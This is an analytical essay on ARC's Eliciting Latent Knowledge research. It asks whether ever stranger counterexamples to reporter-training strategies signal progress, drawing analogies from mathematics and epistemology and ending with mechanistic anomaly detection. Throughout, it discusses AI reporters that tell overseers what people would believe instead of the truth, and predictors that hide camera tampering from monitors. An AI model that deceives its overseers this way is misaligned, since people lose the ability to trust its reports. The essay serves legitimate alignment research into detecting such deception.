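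Mathematicians have found strange examples of what turned out to be the ordinary case. A number is *algebraic* if it is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, as the square root of 2 is a root of *x*² − 2, and *transcendental* if it is not. In 1844 Joseph Liouville proved that transcendental numbers exist. He showed that if an irrational number is a root of such a polynomial of degree *d*, then no fraction with denominator *q* comes closer to it than *c*/*q*^*d*, for some positive constant *c* that depends on the number. He could therefore construct a transcendental number by building one that fractions approximate too closely to satisfy this bound for any *d*.

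His best-known example is 0.110001000…, with a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and a 0 everywhere else. Cutting it off after the *k*th 1 gives a fraction with denominator *q* = 10^(*k*!). The next 1 comes at place (*k* + 1)!, so the error is less than 2/*q*^(*k* + 1). As *k* grows, the exponent exceeds any fixed degree *d*, so the number cannot be a root of any of these polynomials.

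This number looks contrived, but almost all real numbers are transcendental. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that one can put all the algebraic numbers in a single infinite list and that one cannot do this with the real numbers. It follows that a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is transcendental with probability 1, even though it has probability zero of having the special property that Liouville used.

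Karl Weierstrass's function of 1872 is a similar case. Many mathematicians had assumed that a continuous curve must have a definite slope at most of its points. Weierstrass considered the sum

*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*^*n* cos(*b*^*n* π*x*), for *n* = 0, 1, 2, …,

where *a* is between 0 and 1, *b* is an odd whole number and *ab* is greater than 1 + 3π/2. The waves get smaller quickly enough for the sum to be continuous, but they also get narrower so quickly that the curve has no slope anywhere. In 1931 Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz each showed that the typical continuous function is like this. Those with a slope at even one point form what topologists call a meagre set, which is negligible in a precise sense.

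Mathematicians had long used *e* and π, which are both transcendental, but Charles Hermite proved this for *e* only in 1873, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it for π in 1882. Liouville used a strange number because he could prove it was transcendental. A breaker has the same reason to choose the Game of Life over a large neural network. The network may defeat the same strategy, but nobody can work out on paper which reporter it would lead to. The counterexamples may therefore be strange because those are the cases people can analyse.

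The comparison shows that a strange example is poor evidence that failures of ELK strategies are rare, but it does not show that they are common. It also has a weakness that helps the case for progress, because developers do not pick predictors at random from all possible ones. Most continuous functions have no slope anywhere, but nearly all the ones engineers write down have slopes. Similarly, gradient descent might reliably find predictors for which a strategy works, even if the strategy fails for almost all others.

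A long search that finds no ordinary counterexample is also some evidence of progress. Its strength depends on whether the breaker would have recognised an ordinary failure. If the breaker could easily analyse small, plain predictors, and every one they tried led to an honest reporter, then having to use a strange predictor suggests that failures are rare among small, plain ones. It suggests much less about large, messy predictors, which nobody could check.

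### Patches that undo one another

The argument also assumes that each patch keeps what earlier patches gained. Penalties do not guarantee this, because training adds them together. Suppose that the direct translator and the human simulator answer the training questions equally well, and that a builder uses two penalties with equal weight. For each penalty, subtract the simulator's value from the translator's. Training prefers the simulator if the two differences add up to more than zero. The numbers in this table are invented:

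| Predictor | Difference in complexity penalty | Difference in computation penalty | Complexity penalty alone | Computation penalty alone | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +3 | Translator | Simulator | Simulator |
| B | +3 | −5 | Simulator | Translator | Translator |
| C | +1 | +1 | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator |

A builder who starts with the complexity penalty and adds the computation penalty fixes the failure on predictor B but causes a new one on predictor A. The combination fails on every predictor where both penalties fail alone, and on no predictor where neither does. If only one fails, the result depends on the sizes of the differences and the weights.

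Even a single penalty can be worse than none. Without a penalty, nobody knows which reporter gradient descent would find, and it might find the translator. But if translation is more complex than simulating a person, a complexity penalty pushes training towards the simulator.

The contest rule partly deals with this problem by requiring a new strategy to cope with all nine features on ARC's list at once. An entrant therefore could not win by defeating the latest counterexample while becoming vulnerable to an older one. ARC also advised anyone proposing a regulariser to have at least one concrete case with all nine features where they could confirm that it favoured the direct translator.

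But one concrete case is a single predictor, and a strategy that works there may fail for others with the same features. It may also fail when some features are missing. ARC's rule is a good test if every feature makes the builder's task harder, since a strategy that copes with all nine should then cope with any smaller selection. This needn't be so. As a silly example, suppose that a builder *rewards* complexity. In ARC's world the translator is more complex than the simulator, so the reward favours it. In a world with a small, simple predictor, the same reward favours the simulator. (A breaker would defeat this strategy even in ARC's world, by padding the simulator with useless code, but a less obvious strategy could have the same defect.)

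The gains do accumulate if the builder trains a separate reporter with each penalty and rejects a plan when any of them reports tampering. This misses tampering only if every reporter misses it, which requires the predictor to be in every failure set. In the table, only predictor C is. Adding another reporter can make the shared failure set smaller but never larger.

Combining penalties probably gives the best case for reading stranger counterexamples as progress. If one penalty fails only for enormous predictors, and another fails only when human belief is settled before the truth, then a predictor has to meet both conditions to defeat the pair. In this case, needing more assumptions does restrict the breaker, provided that the penalties cannot fail in other ways.

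Using many reporters has drawbacks, though. Any reporter that sounds false alarms will make the builder reject good plans, and adding reporters can only increase the number of false alarms. Training them also takes computation, which is manageable if each needs little compared with the predictor. And the reporters may well miss the same tampering. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing some act of tampering, three of them would all miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. But three human simulators would all report what the footage appears to show, so adding the second and third would hardly help.

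### A remainder that never goes away

Suppose now that every patch keeps the earlier gains, and that someone has a way to measure the size of a failure set. A strategy starts out failing for every predictor. The first patch removes a quarter of all predictors from the failure set, the next removes an eighth, the next a sixteenth, and so on. The total removed is

1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

After *n* patches, the strategy still fails for 1/2 + 1/2^(*n* + 1) of all predictors, which is about 50.05 per cent after ten patches. The builder has succeeded ten times, and each time the breaker has had to find a predictor that the earlier patches did not cover. But the strategy will still fail for more than half of all predictors, however many patches the builder adds.

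If each patch a builder adds removes half of the *remaining* failures, the strategy fails for less than 0.1 per cent of predictors after ten patches. That might be a great improvement in practice, if the measure over predictors reflects what developers actually train. Under its worst-case standard, ARC would still reject the strategy after any finite number of patches.

Both builders could leave the same record of proposals and counterexamples, because the record shows that each patch removed some failures but not how many. To tell the builders apart, someone would have to estimate the size of the failure set after each patch, and nobody has done this for any of ARC's strategies.

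Christiano and colleagues hoped their method would lead either to a strategy that appears to work on paper, or to a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and weakens the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. If such a test case exists, researchers could keep fixing other failures without ever solving it. Those fixes would be real gains, but they wouldn't bring researchers closer to a worst-case solution, because none would exist.

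Some of the difficulty may also lie outside the cases that the patches deal with. Christiano and colleagues tentatively divided ELK into two main parts, ontology identification and *learned optimisation*, where the predictor contains its own search or goal-directed process. They had a rough hope of handling learned optimisation by searching for the knowledge in such a process and applying ELK to the process in turn. But they were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. If it made up 5 per cent, a complete solution to the Bayes net cases would leave 95 per cent of the difficulty unresolved.

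They also thought they would have made significant progress by the time people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI really knew its answer was wrong. This sign depends on how clear the failure is rather than how strange the predictor is. In 2021 they judged that all existing approaches failed unambiguously, so they were still short of that point.

### Bad reporters that have to translate

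One of ARC's better reasons for thinking it had made progress doesn't show up in a count of predictors. The first human simulator had no part that could locate the diamond among the predictor's variables. But the reporter that stops once either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is safe must look for the truth to apply half of its rule.

Christiano and colleagues saw an opportunity for the builder if a bad reporter does something like direct translation internally. The builder might be able to extract the translator using imitative generalisation. Very roughly, this means looking for something people could use to answer questions well, rather than for a finished reporter. Translation is useful to the bad reporter, so it might be useful to people too, and they could use it without the reporter's rule about what people will believe.

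This would change the kind of problem that remains. The builder would have to separate a useful part from a harmful one, instead of looking for an objective that makes translating worthwhile. A breaker could answer that the two parts may be too entangled for any search to separate. But the breaker would then have to explain why the entangled reporter still does better on the penalty than an honest one, which might be difficult if entangling the parts takes extra computation.

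The gain holds only when the penalty works as intended. If inference in the human net is easy enough on all the training questions, the plain human simulator still uses the least computation, and it contains nothing worth extracting.

Christiano and colleagues saw promise in two further directions. One was to combine the penalty for fitting many predictors with other checks that use a reporter's consistency to compress the description of the predictor, which they thought might plausibly lead to an attack on the full problem. The other was to tell an honest reporter from a doctored one by the *reasons* for their consistency, since both can give consistent answers. An honest reporter is consistent because the world is, while a doctored one is consistent because it has arranged its answers. They expected this to raise old philosophical questions, but thought it might help to have two concrete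 reporters to distinguish. Both directions are leads for a builder to follow, and they would be just as useful if the counterexamples had been ordinary.

### Safety in practice and understanding

If "stranger" means "less probable", then later patches do less for practical safety than earlier ones. If a strategy fails for 20 per cent of the predictors that developers are likely to train, a patch that reduces this to 5 per cent prevents failure in 15 cases out of a hundred, and a second patch that reduces it to 1 per cent prevents failure in four more. Once the breaker has to describe a case that almost nobody expects to see, fixing the strategy to handle that case makes almost no difference to real systems. So if the strangeness of the counterexamples shows that AI is now safer, most of the improvement came from the earlier patches, and the next one will probably add little.

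The calculation assumes that failures happen at random. A patch is worth more if it removes a rare failure that the SmartVault's planner would seek out.

The builder–breaker game can produce strategies and descriptions of when they fail, but not these percentages, because the breaker only has to show that a failure is possible. Christiano and colleagues argued that this would be useful even if ELK has no worst-case solution, because developers who have already thought about alternatives can switch to one sooner if experiments show that an existing method is breaking down. They also expected a best guess at how to do ELK in practice to use many of the ideas in their 2021 report.

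Experimenters can also use the failure conditions to decide what to look for. A developer considering the penalty on downstream variables could test, in models small enough to inspect, whether working out what people will believe takes less of the predictor's computation than working out what is true. A developer who prefers a complexity penalty could measure how quickly each reporter grows as the predictor grows.

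Christiano and colleagues gave two more practical reasons. Some people hope to avoid the problem by relying on debate and similar methods until AI systems can help to solve alignment. Knowing where ELK fails would show how far to trust those methods, and in particular when it is unsafe to let a system learn part of a task from results alone. People may also later hand the search for better methods to AI systems, and they will be better able to oversee that work if they have already done some of it themselves.

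The case that stranger counterexamples show better understanding is stronger than the case that they show a solution is near, and it doesn't depend on the size of any failure set. Christiano compared worst-case alignment with *P* versus *NP*, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *My research methodology* mentions that researchers working on *P* versus *NP* have won "consolation prizes", which are results about why the question is so hard to settle. They have proved, for instance, that certain broad families of argument cannot settle it. Such results save people from wasting years on an approach that cannot work, but they do not show how far away a proof is.

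ARC's list of assumptions is much less rigorous than those theorems, but it has a similar use. In the contest, nine of the 17 families of proposals failed under assumptions ARC had already made, so researchers who knew the list could have rejected them without inventing new counterexamples. This is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide, because ARC both wrote the list and judged the entries. It is still evidence that ARC had learned something general about how these strategies fail, and it comes from old counterexamples that kept working rather than from new, stranger ones.

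## The case that a worst-case standard always yields strange predictors

The later counterexamples may be strange because of the order in which the breaker chooses them, rather than because failures have become rare, as the progress reading holds. A breaker who may use any coherent predictor usually starts with an easy one. The builder then repairs the strategy to handle it, and the breaker has to choose the next from the harder ones that remain.

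### Why the next case is stranger

Suppose someone could rank all possible predictors by strangeness, and a strategy fails only on numbers 3, 7 and 12. The breaker looks for the simplest counterexample and finds number 3. The builder patches the strategy, the breaker moves on to 7, and after another patch, to 12. The third patch removes the last failure, so the builder has solved the problem. Now suppose another strategy fails on 3, 7, 12, 20, 33 and so on without end. Its first three rounds look the same. An observer who has seen only those rounds knows that the builder could repair individual failures, but not whether any failures remain.

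The counterexamples become more contrived because of how the players choose them, which is a selection effect. This happens whether the failures are about to run out or never will, as long as the breaker takes roughly the simplest case available and patches do not bring old failures back.

Programmers use the same loop in a technique called counterexample-guided synthesis. One program proposes code that gives the right output on a short list of inputs. A second program, the checker, searches for an input where the code fails and adds it to the list, and the first program tries again. Each counterexample must be new, so if only 256 inputs are possible, there can be at most 256 counterexamples. If the number of inputs is infinite, the loop may run forever, and you can't tell from the length of the list how many failures remain. The loop succeeds when the checker covers every input and finds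 no error, but a breaker in ELK cannot check every possible predictor.

The contest added a selection effect. ARC gave full prizes only for strategies it could not break without adding to the test case, so by definition every winning entry came with a new assumption. In *Consider trying the ELK contest*, Karnofsky described an entrant's task as a single "move and counter-move". That made the contest easier to enter than an open research problem, but also meant that nobody had to show that the moves would ever end. An outside account, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), describes ARC as wanting to maximise the number of pessimistic assumptions needed before a strategy can fail. That number will tend to rise if researchers select strategies for it.

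The selection effect predicts that counterexamples will tend to become more contrived within one line of repairs, but not steadily across the whole record. The continuity penalty started a new line, so the breaker could defeat it with a fairly ordinary predictor that stores sentences. Breakers also miss simple counterexamples and find them later. The uneven record is therefore consistent with the selection effect, but also with real progress along several separate lines.

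### How much evidence the strangeness provides

Bayes' rule shows how little an observation is worth if it would probably occur either way. Let *N* be the hypothesis that researchers are near a worst-case solution, and let *G* be the observation that their counterexamples grow stranger. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that *N* starts with a probability of 50 per cent, that *G* has a probability of 0.95 if *N* is true, and that it has a probability of 0.90 if *N* is false. Then

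*P*(*N* given *G*) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

Someone who began undecided would still be almost undecided. The rounds are not separate pieces of evidence, because the same method of choosing cases produces the trend in all of them. If they were independent, ten rounds would raise the probability to 63 per cent on these numbers, and it would take 26 to pass 80 per cent.

The counterexamples would have been more informative if they had not grown stranger. That outcome has a probability of 0.05 if a solution is near and 0.10 if not, so observing it would lower the probability that a solution is near from a half to a third. On these assumptions, though, the outcome is unlikely.

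A supporter of the progress reading can dispute the figure of 0.90, because ordinary counterexamples might often keep working even if a solution were far away. With a probability of 0.5, the same calculation gives about 66 per cent. This objection has some force, since a breaker facing a useless patch can reuse the previous counterexample, as ARC did with about half of the families in its contest. Growing strangeness is therefore evidence that the builder's patches at least work on their targets. But once a patch works on its target, the breaker needs a new counterexample whether a solution is near or far away, so a figure close to 0.90 seems reasonable.

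By contrast, another observation, such as a patch written for one counterexample that turns out to defeat several others, might have a probability of 0.4 if a solution is near and 0.1 if it is not. Starting again from 50 per cent, the probability of *N* rises to 80 per cent. This observation is less likely than growing strangeness on either hypothesis, but it is four times as likely if a solution is near as if it is not, and only this ratio affects the result.

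### A recipe for breaking penalties

The worst-case reading is more convincing if the breaker has a recipe, because a recipe can keep producing counterexamples however good the builder's latest patch is. Several of the ELK breaks follow one:

1. Check that the penalty on the human simulator depends only on the human model.
2. Enlarge the predictor until the penalty on the direct translator is higher.

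Let *h* be the size of the human model and *n* the size of the predictor. The simulator's penalty is *S*(*h*), which stays the same as the predictor grows, and the translator's is *T*(*n*). If *T*(*n*) grows without limit, it eventually exceeds *S*(*h*), and the breaker doesn't need to know anything else about the penalty.

The break of the complexity penalty follows the recipe exactly. The break of the speed penalty also follows it, if inference in the human net is easy enough on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues nearly state the recipe themselves when they discuss consistency checks. They write that looking consistent "mostly depends on the human model", so a reporter may be able to do it with effort that does not grow with the predictor. The breaker's intermediate model removed the one remaining dependence on the predictor's size, so the recipe applied again. Obfuscation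 fits too, because the disguise adds only a fixed amount to the simulator's penalty.

The counterexample to the penalty on downstream variables fits this argument poorly. In that counterexample, the human simulator has to wait for the predicted footage, so a larger predictor increases the computation both reporters need. In a very large net, stopping early would save the bad reporter computation, but training would favor it only if human belief is settled before the truth is, and making the net larger does not guarantee that.

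The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors is another poor fit, because the counterexample to it needs a network that grows while its description stays short, and larger networks usually have longer descriptions. Christiano and colleagues note that the failure is unsurprising here. They had hoped that the reporter's parameters would do "double duty" by also helping to describe the predictor, but a very simple predictor has little to describe.

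The strategies based on better labels have no penalty to exploit, but a different method breaks them. The reporter imitates the best judgement that went into the labels, and the AI then exploits something beyond that judgement. This worked against labels from observers, from operators and from people taught by AI assistants, and in the contest it worked against increasingly careful evaluators. It should keep working as long as the labels come from people who know less than the predictor, and without that gap ELK would not be a problem.

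### Adding more penalties of the same kind

If the first recipe works against every penalty in a collection, it also works against their sum, because the simulator's total stays fixed while the translator's total still grows with the predictor. This holds for any fixed, positive weights. In the table's invented example, each penalty adds one unit to the translator's total for every variable in the predictor, while the three penalties add a million, a billion and a trillion units to the simulator's.

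| Penalties in use | Simulator's total | Translator's total | Predictor size at which training starts to prefer the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10^6 | *n* | 10^6 variables |
| Two | 10^6 + 10^9 | 2*n* | About 5 × 10^8 variables |
| Three | 10^6 + 10^9 + 10^12 | 3*n* | About 3 × 10^11 variables |

The breaker needs a far larger predictor each time, and the counterexamples may come to look absurd. The third penalty is enough in practice if nobody ever builds a predictor with more than 10^11 variables. But under the worst-case standard, the third strategy fails just as the first did, and so would a strategy with a hundred such penalties.

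The builder can escape by choosing the penalty after measuring the predictor. This would require a general rule for producing penalties, which is a different task from finding a fourth penalty. The rule would have to penalize the simulator as heavily as necessary without penalizing the translator more than before. The simulator's penalty would then grow with the predictor, and the first step of the recipe would fail. A builder could also look for a description of the translator whose length does not grow with the predictor, or for a way to choose between reporters without comparing totals.

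Christiano and colleagues had at least a rough idea of each kind. They considered using training questions that force the simulator to make ever harder inferences, and a shorter translator that defines each concept by only a few facts.

Their third idea, and probably the one they were most excited about, was to examine why a reporter is consistent. For example, people might expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will usually still be there after eleven. One could check that the reporter respects this expectation by running the whole model on many inputs. But if one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes, another represents it at eleven, and a large weight connects them, that weight explains the consistency far more quickly. A human simulator, by contrast, is consistent because it searches for explanations that people would find consistent.

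A builder could prefer reporters whose consistency has a short explanation, though this still means comparing reporters by the length of their explanations. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version that works more like testing the hypothesis that the predictor and the people are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. The test compares how probable the explanation for the reporter's consistency would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be for a random reporter. The builder accepts the reporter if the ratio is large enough to outweigh the initial improbability of the hypothesis. A larger predictor does not obviously defeat this test. But the test is too vague to count as a strategy yet, because Christiano and colleagues could not say what an explanation is or how to find one.

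How far-fetched the recipe's ingredients are depends partly on how quickly AI systems outgrow human concepts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an objection quoted by Astral Codex Ten, expects that a system may suddenly begin to gain abilities by means other than gradient descent, and that its concepts could then quickly become unreadable to the reporter. He compares this to scientists who have decoded the visual cortex of early primates and then have to interpret a creature that is thinking about topology. Soares uses the argument to doubt that ELK deals with the hardest part of alignment. If he is right about the speed, an enormous gap between the predictor and the human model is fairly likely, and a breaker who assumes one is not making a very contrived assumption.

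### Counterexamples to theories of knowledge

An analogy comes from epistemology, where many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

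One early repair required that the believer not rely on any false premise. Smith relies on the false premise that Jones will get the job, so the repaired definition correctly denies that he has knowledge. Alvin Goldman published a harder case in 1976. Henry is driving through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He believes that it is a barn and does not appear to have reasoned from anything false, but many philosophers still deny that he knows it is one. Other philosophers proposed further conditions, and the counterexamples became more elaborate.

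Linda Zagzebski gave a general recipe for such counterexamples in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994). It starts with a belief that meets every condition in a definition of knowledge except truth, and that is false through bad luck. It then adds a separate piece of good luck that makes the belief true. In her example, a doctor has excellent evidence that a patient has virus X, but an unknown virus Y is causing all the symptoms. The patient has also caught virus X, too recently for it to have had any effect, so the doctor's belief is true only by accident.

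Zagzebski's recipe works against any definition of knowledge in which a belief can satisfy the other conditions and still be false. Adding another condition that a false belief could meet does not help, no matter how many earlier cases it handles. A philosopher needs a different approach, such as requiring conditions that guarantee truth or ruling out luck directly. A builder who keeps adding penalties is in a similar position if the same recipe can defeat each one. But the ELK recipe is less general than Zagzebski's, since some of the breaks do not follow it and nobody has shown that it can defeat every possible penalty. ARC thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies.

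In *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003), Brian Weatherson argued that knowledge might be justified true belief after all. He treated our judgements about cases as evidence, but held that a theory that is simple, identifies an important property and agrees with most of those judgements may be right even if it conflicts with a few of them about odd cases. If the justified-true-belief theory is right in this way, we should accept that Smith, in Gettier's counterexample, does have knowledge.

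Applied to a simple strategy that fails only in freakish cases, Weatherson's argument supports at most the conclusion that the strategy may be worth using. A philosopher can reject a counterexample by deciding that Smith knew after all, but a builder cannot decide that a stolen diamond is still in the vault. A critic could therefore accept that the strategy may be worth using and still say that it has failed the worst-case standard.

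### Counterexamples to Euler's formula

Strange cases played a more helpful part in the history of Euler's polyhedron formula, which Imre Lakatos reconstructed in *Proofs and Refutations*. If a solid has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* flat faces, the formula is

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In a well-known proof, Augustin-Louis Cauchy imagined removing one face, stretching the rest flat and simplifying the resulting network step by step.

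Critics then found solids that break the formula. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A square picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. One could insist that these are not real polyhedra, a response Lakatos calls "monster-barring". He preferred to ask which step of the proof fails for them. If you remove one face of either solid, you cannot stretch the rest flat, so mathematicians could restrict the theorem to solids for which this step works.

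They also found a more general formula, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*, which holds for a single closed surface with *g* holes through it, provided its faces have no holes of their own. The picture frame has one hole, so the answer should be 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, and each contributes 2. The strange solids are ordinary cases of this theorem, which also gives the right answer for many solids nobody had considered when the argument began.

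The counterexamples to Euler's formula were at least as odd as those in epistemology, but they were more useful because each pointed to a specific faulty step, and the repair covered far more than the case that prompted it. Some ELK counterexamples also point to a faulty step. The one with a large predictor, for example, shows that translation is simpler than simulation only when the predictor's concepts are close enough to human ones.

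But while a mathematician can restrict a theorem to the solids for which the proof works, a builder who accepts the worst-case standard must handle whatever predictor gradient descent might produce. So only one of the two improvements to Euler's theorem, the more general formula, has a counterpart that would satisfy ARC.

### Two endings and a third possibility

ARC hoped for one of two outcomes: a strategy that works in theory, or a single test case that defeats every strategy. In *My research methodology*, Christiano had similarly predicted that a failed search in his wider research would probably reveal some "hard cases" for alignment, which he describes as simple situations where serious misalignment feels inevitable. A long run of ever stranger cases, each defeating a single strategy, matches neither outcome. Nor does it clearly suggest that the second is near, since Christiano expected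 the decisive cases to be simple.

Three statements help to show why the game might not end in either way:

- Some strategy works for every predictor.
- Some predictor defeats every strategy.
- Every strategy fails for some predictor.

ELK has a worst-case solution if some single strategy works for every predictor, and has none if every strategy fails for at least one predictor. One predictor could make every strategy fail, but each strategy could also fail for a different predictor. In the second case, ELK would have no worst-case solution, and ARC would never find its single decisive test case. The fixed penalties in the earlier table follow this pattern if the builder can always add another penalty, because each total fails for some size of predictor but no single size makes them all fail.

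A commenter on Christiano's post quoted the computer scientist Nancy Lynch on how to prove that no algorithm can perform a given task. Lynch and her colleagues often alternated between looking for an algorithm and looking for a proof that none exists, switching whenever they got stuck. She advised against working only on the impossibility proof, because "some algorithm may surface".

This resembles the builder–breaker game, but Lynch's negative side is more ambitious, because an impossibility proof has to cover every algorithm, while a breaker can win the round by defeating one strategy or family of strategies. To work as Lynch did, the breaker would have to ask what the breaks have in common and whether any strategy could avoid it. The recipe for breaking penalties is a modest step in this direction. Christiano told the same commenter that once nobody could think of a way for an algorithm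 to fail, researchers would instead try to explain why no failure is possible. In 2021 he thought this was still a long way off.

In April 2022 ARC had neither solved the problem nor shown that it was unsolvable. Astral Codex Ten quotes a summary that Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, gave after about nine months of work on the problem. Xu thought ARC had mostly ruled out an easy solution by a "simple trick" but had not found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. That is lower than Christiano's 50 per cent, but the gap may reflect a disagreement between the two rather than a loss of confidence by either.

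Xu did not think ARC was likely to settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. He also said ARC might stop if it worked for a long time without tangible progress. The reasons he gave for continuing were that several lines of work were still open and that ARC was still learning from them. He did not mention that the counterexamples had become stranger.

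### If strangeness is no fault

Outsiders notice that the counterexamples are odd. Astral Codex Ten warns readers that many of ARC's objections will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and calls the scheme that breaks the compression proposal "heroically perverse". A defender of ARC's method could reply that oddness doesn't count against a counterexample under a worst-case standard, and that the evidence of progress is what researchers learn each time a proposal fails.

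Christiano and colleagues defend their method partly by saying that they always work with strategies and counterexamples they believe they can make precise. If they try to make one precise and cannot, they say they treat that as a failure to learn from. They add that every counterexample traces back to a situation in which a powerful AI system deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity. They also argue that the worst-case standard greatly narrows the search, if the game can be won at all.

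The 2021 report shows some of this learning. Several of its later ideas addressed the reason an earlier penalty had failed, not just the example that exposed the failure. For instance, after the penalty for fitting many predictors failed on a very simple predictor, Christiano and colleagues suggested compressing the reporter as well, which they expected to be most useful in that case.

This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't support the argument from strangeness. If we don't discount a counterexample for being odd, we shouldn't credit the strategy it defeats for that oddity either. Researchers can learn as much from a plain case, such as the predictor that stores sentences, as from a strange one. They could also keep learning this way even if ELK had no worst-case solution, because they would be learning why strategies fail.

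### Observations that would separate the readings

A patch that defeats counterexamples it was not designed for would be much better evidence of progress than another strange predictor. The contest did not test for this, because ARC published its counterexamples in advance and required every winning strategy to survive them. In a better test, ARC would keep some counterexamples secret until builders had designed a strategy to handle the published ones. The strategy should survive many of the hidden cases if it is general, but few if each patch handles only its own target. Someone other than the builders would have to choose the hidden cases, and those cases would have to differ in more than the size of the predictor.

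If the breaker can find every new counterexample by enlarging the predictor, another one shows only that this method still works. Failures may be getting harder to find if the method stops working and each new counterexample takes a new idea and a longer search. ARC's list is a poor guide to whether this is happening, because a new assumption doesn't always reflect a new idea.

A single test case that defeated every proposal would support the view that worst-case ELK is impossible, especially if the case were simple enough for people to see why nothing works. The variety of the defeated proposals would matter more than their number. The Alignment Research Center found that many contest entries converged on the same approaches, so a case that defeated them all would defeat far fewer independent ideas than there were entries. A builder might still find an approach that nobody had entered.

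A proof would be more decisive, but it is hard to say what a proof about ELK would have to show without a formal definition of what a model knows. Researchers could start with a smaller setting, such as the Game of Life, where the predictor, the observations and both reporters can all be defined exactly. They might prove that some training objective continues to favour the direct translator as the objects grow larger, which would show that the recipe fails in at least one world. Or they might prove that every objective based on length and running time eventually favours the human simulator. That would rule out a large class of strategies, but not those that examine the reasons for a reporter's consistency.

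## What happened to the proposals after 2022

ARC had expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why ELK is hard. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 post for ARC, Christiano wrote that ARC had shifted almost entirely to one idea from the 2021 report: examining the reasons for a reporter's consistency. The two core difficulties he named were defining what counts as an explanation of a complex model's behaviour and finding such explanations automatically.

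On a generous reading, this partly met the forecast, because ARC could now name the steps it did not know how to carry out. But these were difficulties with one plan. Christiano suspected that a failure to find explanations might indicate a more general obstacle to ELK, though he had no argument that every strategy would face it.

### Looking for the normal reason

In the earlier strategies, researchers trained a reporter and tried to make training favour honesty. In the new plan, they try to explain why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. They collect cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, and find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights produce those forecasts. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, they check whether π still accounts for the forecast, and flag the case if it does not. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly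 detection*.

Suppose the explanation π is that cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes between frames. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the atoms change, so π no longer explains the picture. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail this check. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but in this case a very large disturbance happened to leave matching atoms in the same positions.

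This method looks for unusual processing, which even an ordinary input can trigger, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let *f*(*x*) be a property of the predictor's output on input *x*, such as the probability it assigns to a safe-looking diamond, and let *E*[*f*] be the average of *f* over the training cases. For a new input *x*\*, the method estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − *E*[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that explain how *f* varies across the training cases.

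This approach replaces the old proposals rather than patching them. The builder no longer compares penalties on two reporters, so the breaker can't win just by enlarging the predictor. But the builder now has to find the explanation π, which may be enormous if the predictor is.

ARC wants arguments like those mathematicians give for conjectures they cannot prove. It does not expect to prove that a predictor's weights make diamonds stay put. For example, about 1 in 13.8 numbers near a million is prime. If "*n* is prime" and "*n* + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about 1 number in 191. They are not quite independent, since *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is, and allowing for such connections changes the estimate to about 1 in 145. Neither estimate is proved, but the second is better because it accounts for connections that the first ignores.

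ARC calls arguments of this kind *heuristic explanations*. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu about the plan, ARC still hoped that a formal theory of such reasoning would mathematically define a mechanistic anomaly.

### False alarms

An explanation of a large predictor will contain many separate reasons, and nobody knows in advance which of them involve tampering. ARC proposed to treat all the rare ones as suspect. The builder picks a small number ε, larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking forecasts might then be the complete set of good reasons. For a new case, the method finds whichever of these sets explains the least, and flags the case if that set leaves the forecast unexplained. The shares in this table are invented, with ε at 1 per cent:

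| Why the diamond looks safe | Share in training | Can a possible set of good reasons leave it out? | New case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No | Accepted |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.7% | No | Accepted |
| The thief's drill breaks | 0.2% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.1% | Yes | Flagged |

Christiano thought that false alarms like the broken drill would be mild and manageable, but he took another kind more seriously. If nobody attempts a robbery in the training cases, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, so the method flags both, even though people want the SmartVault for its clever defences. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that wanting an AI to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

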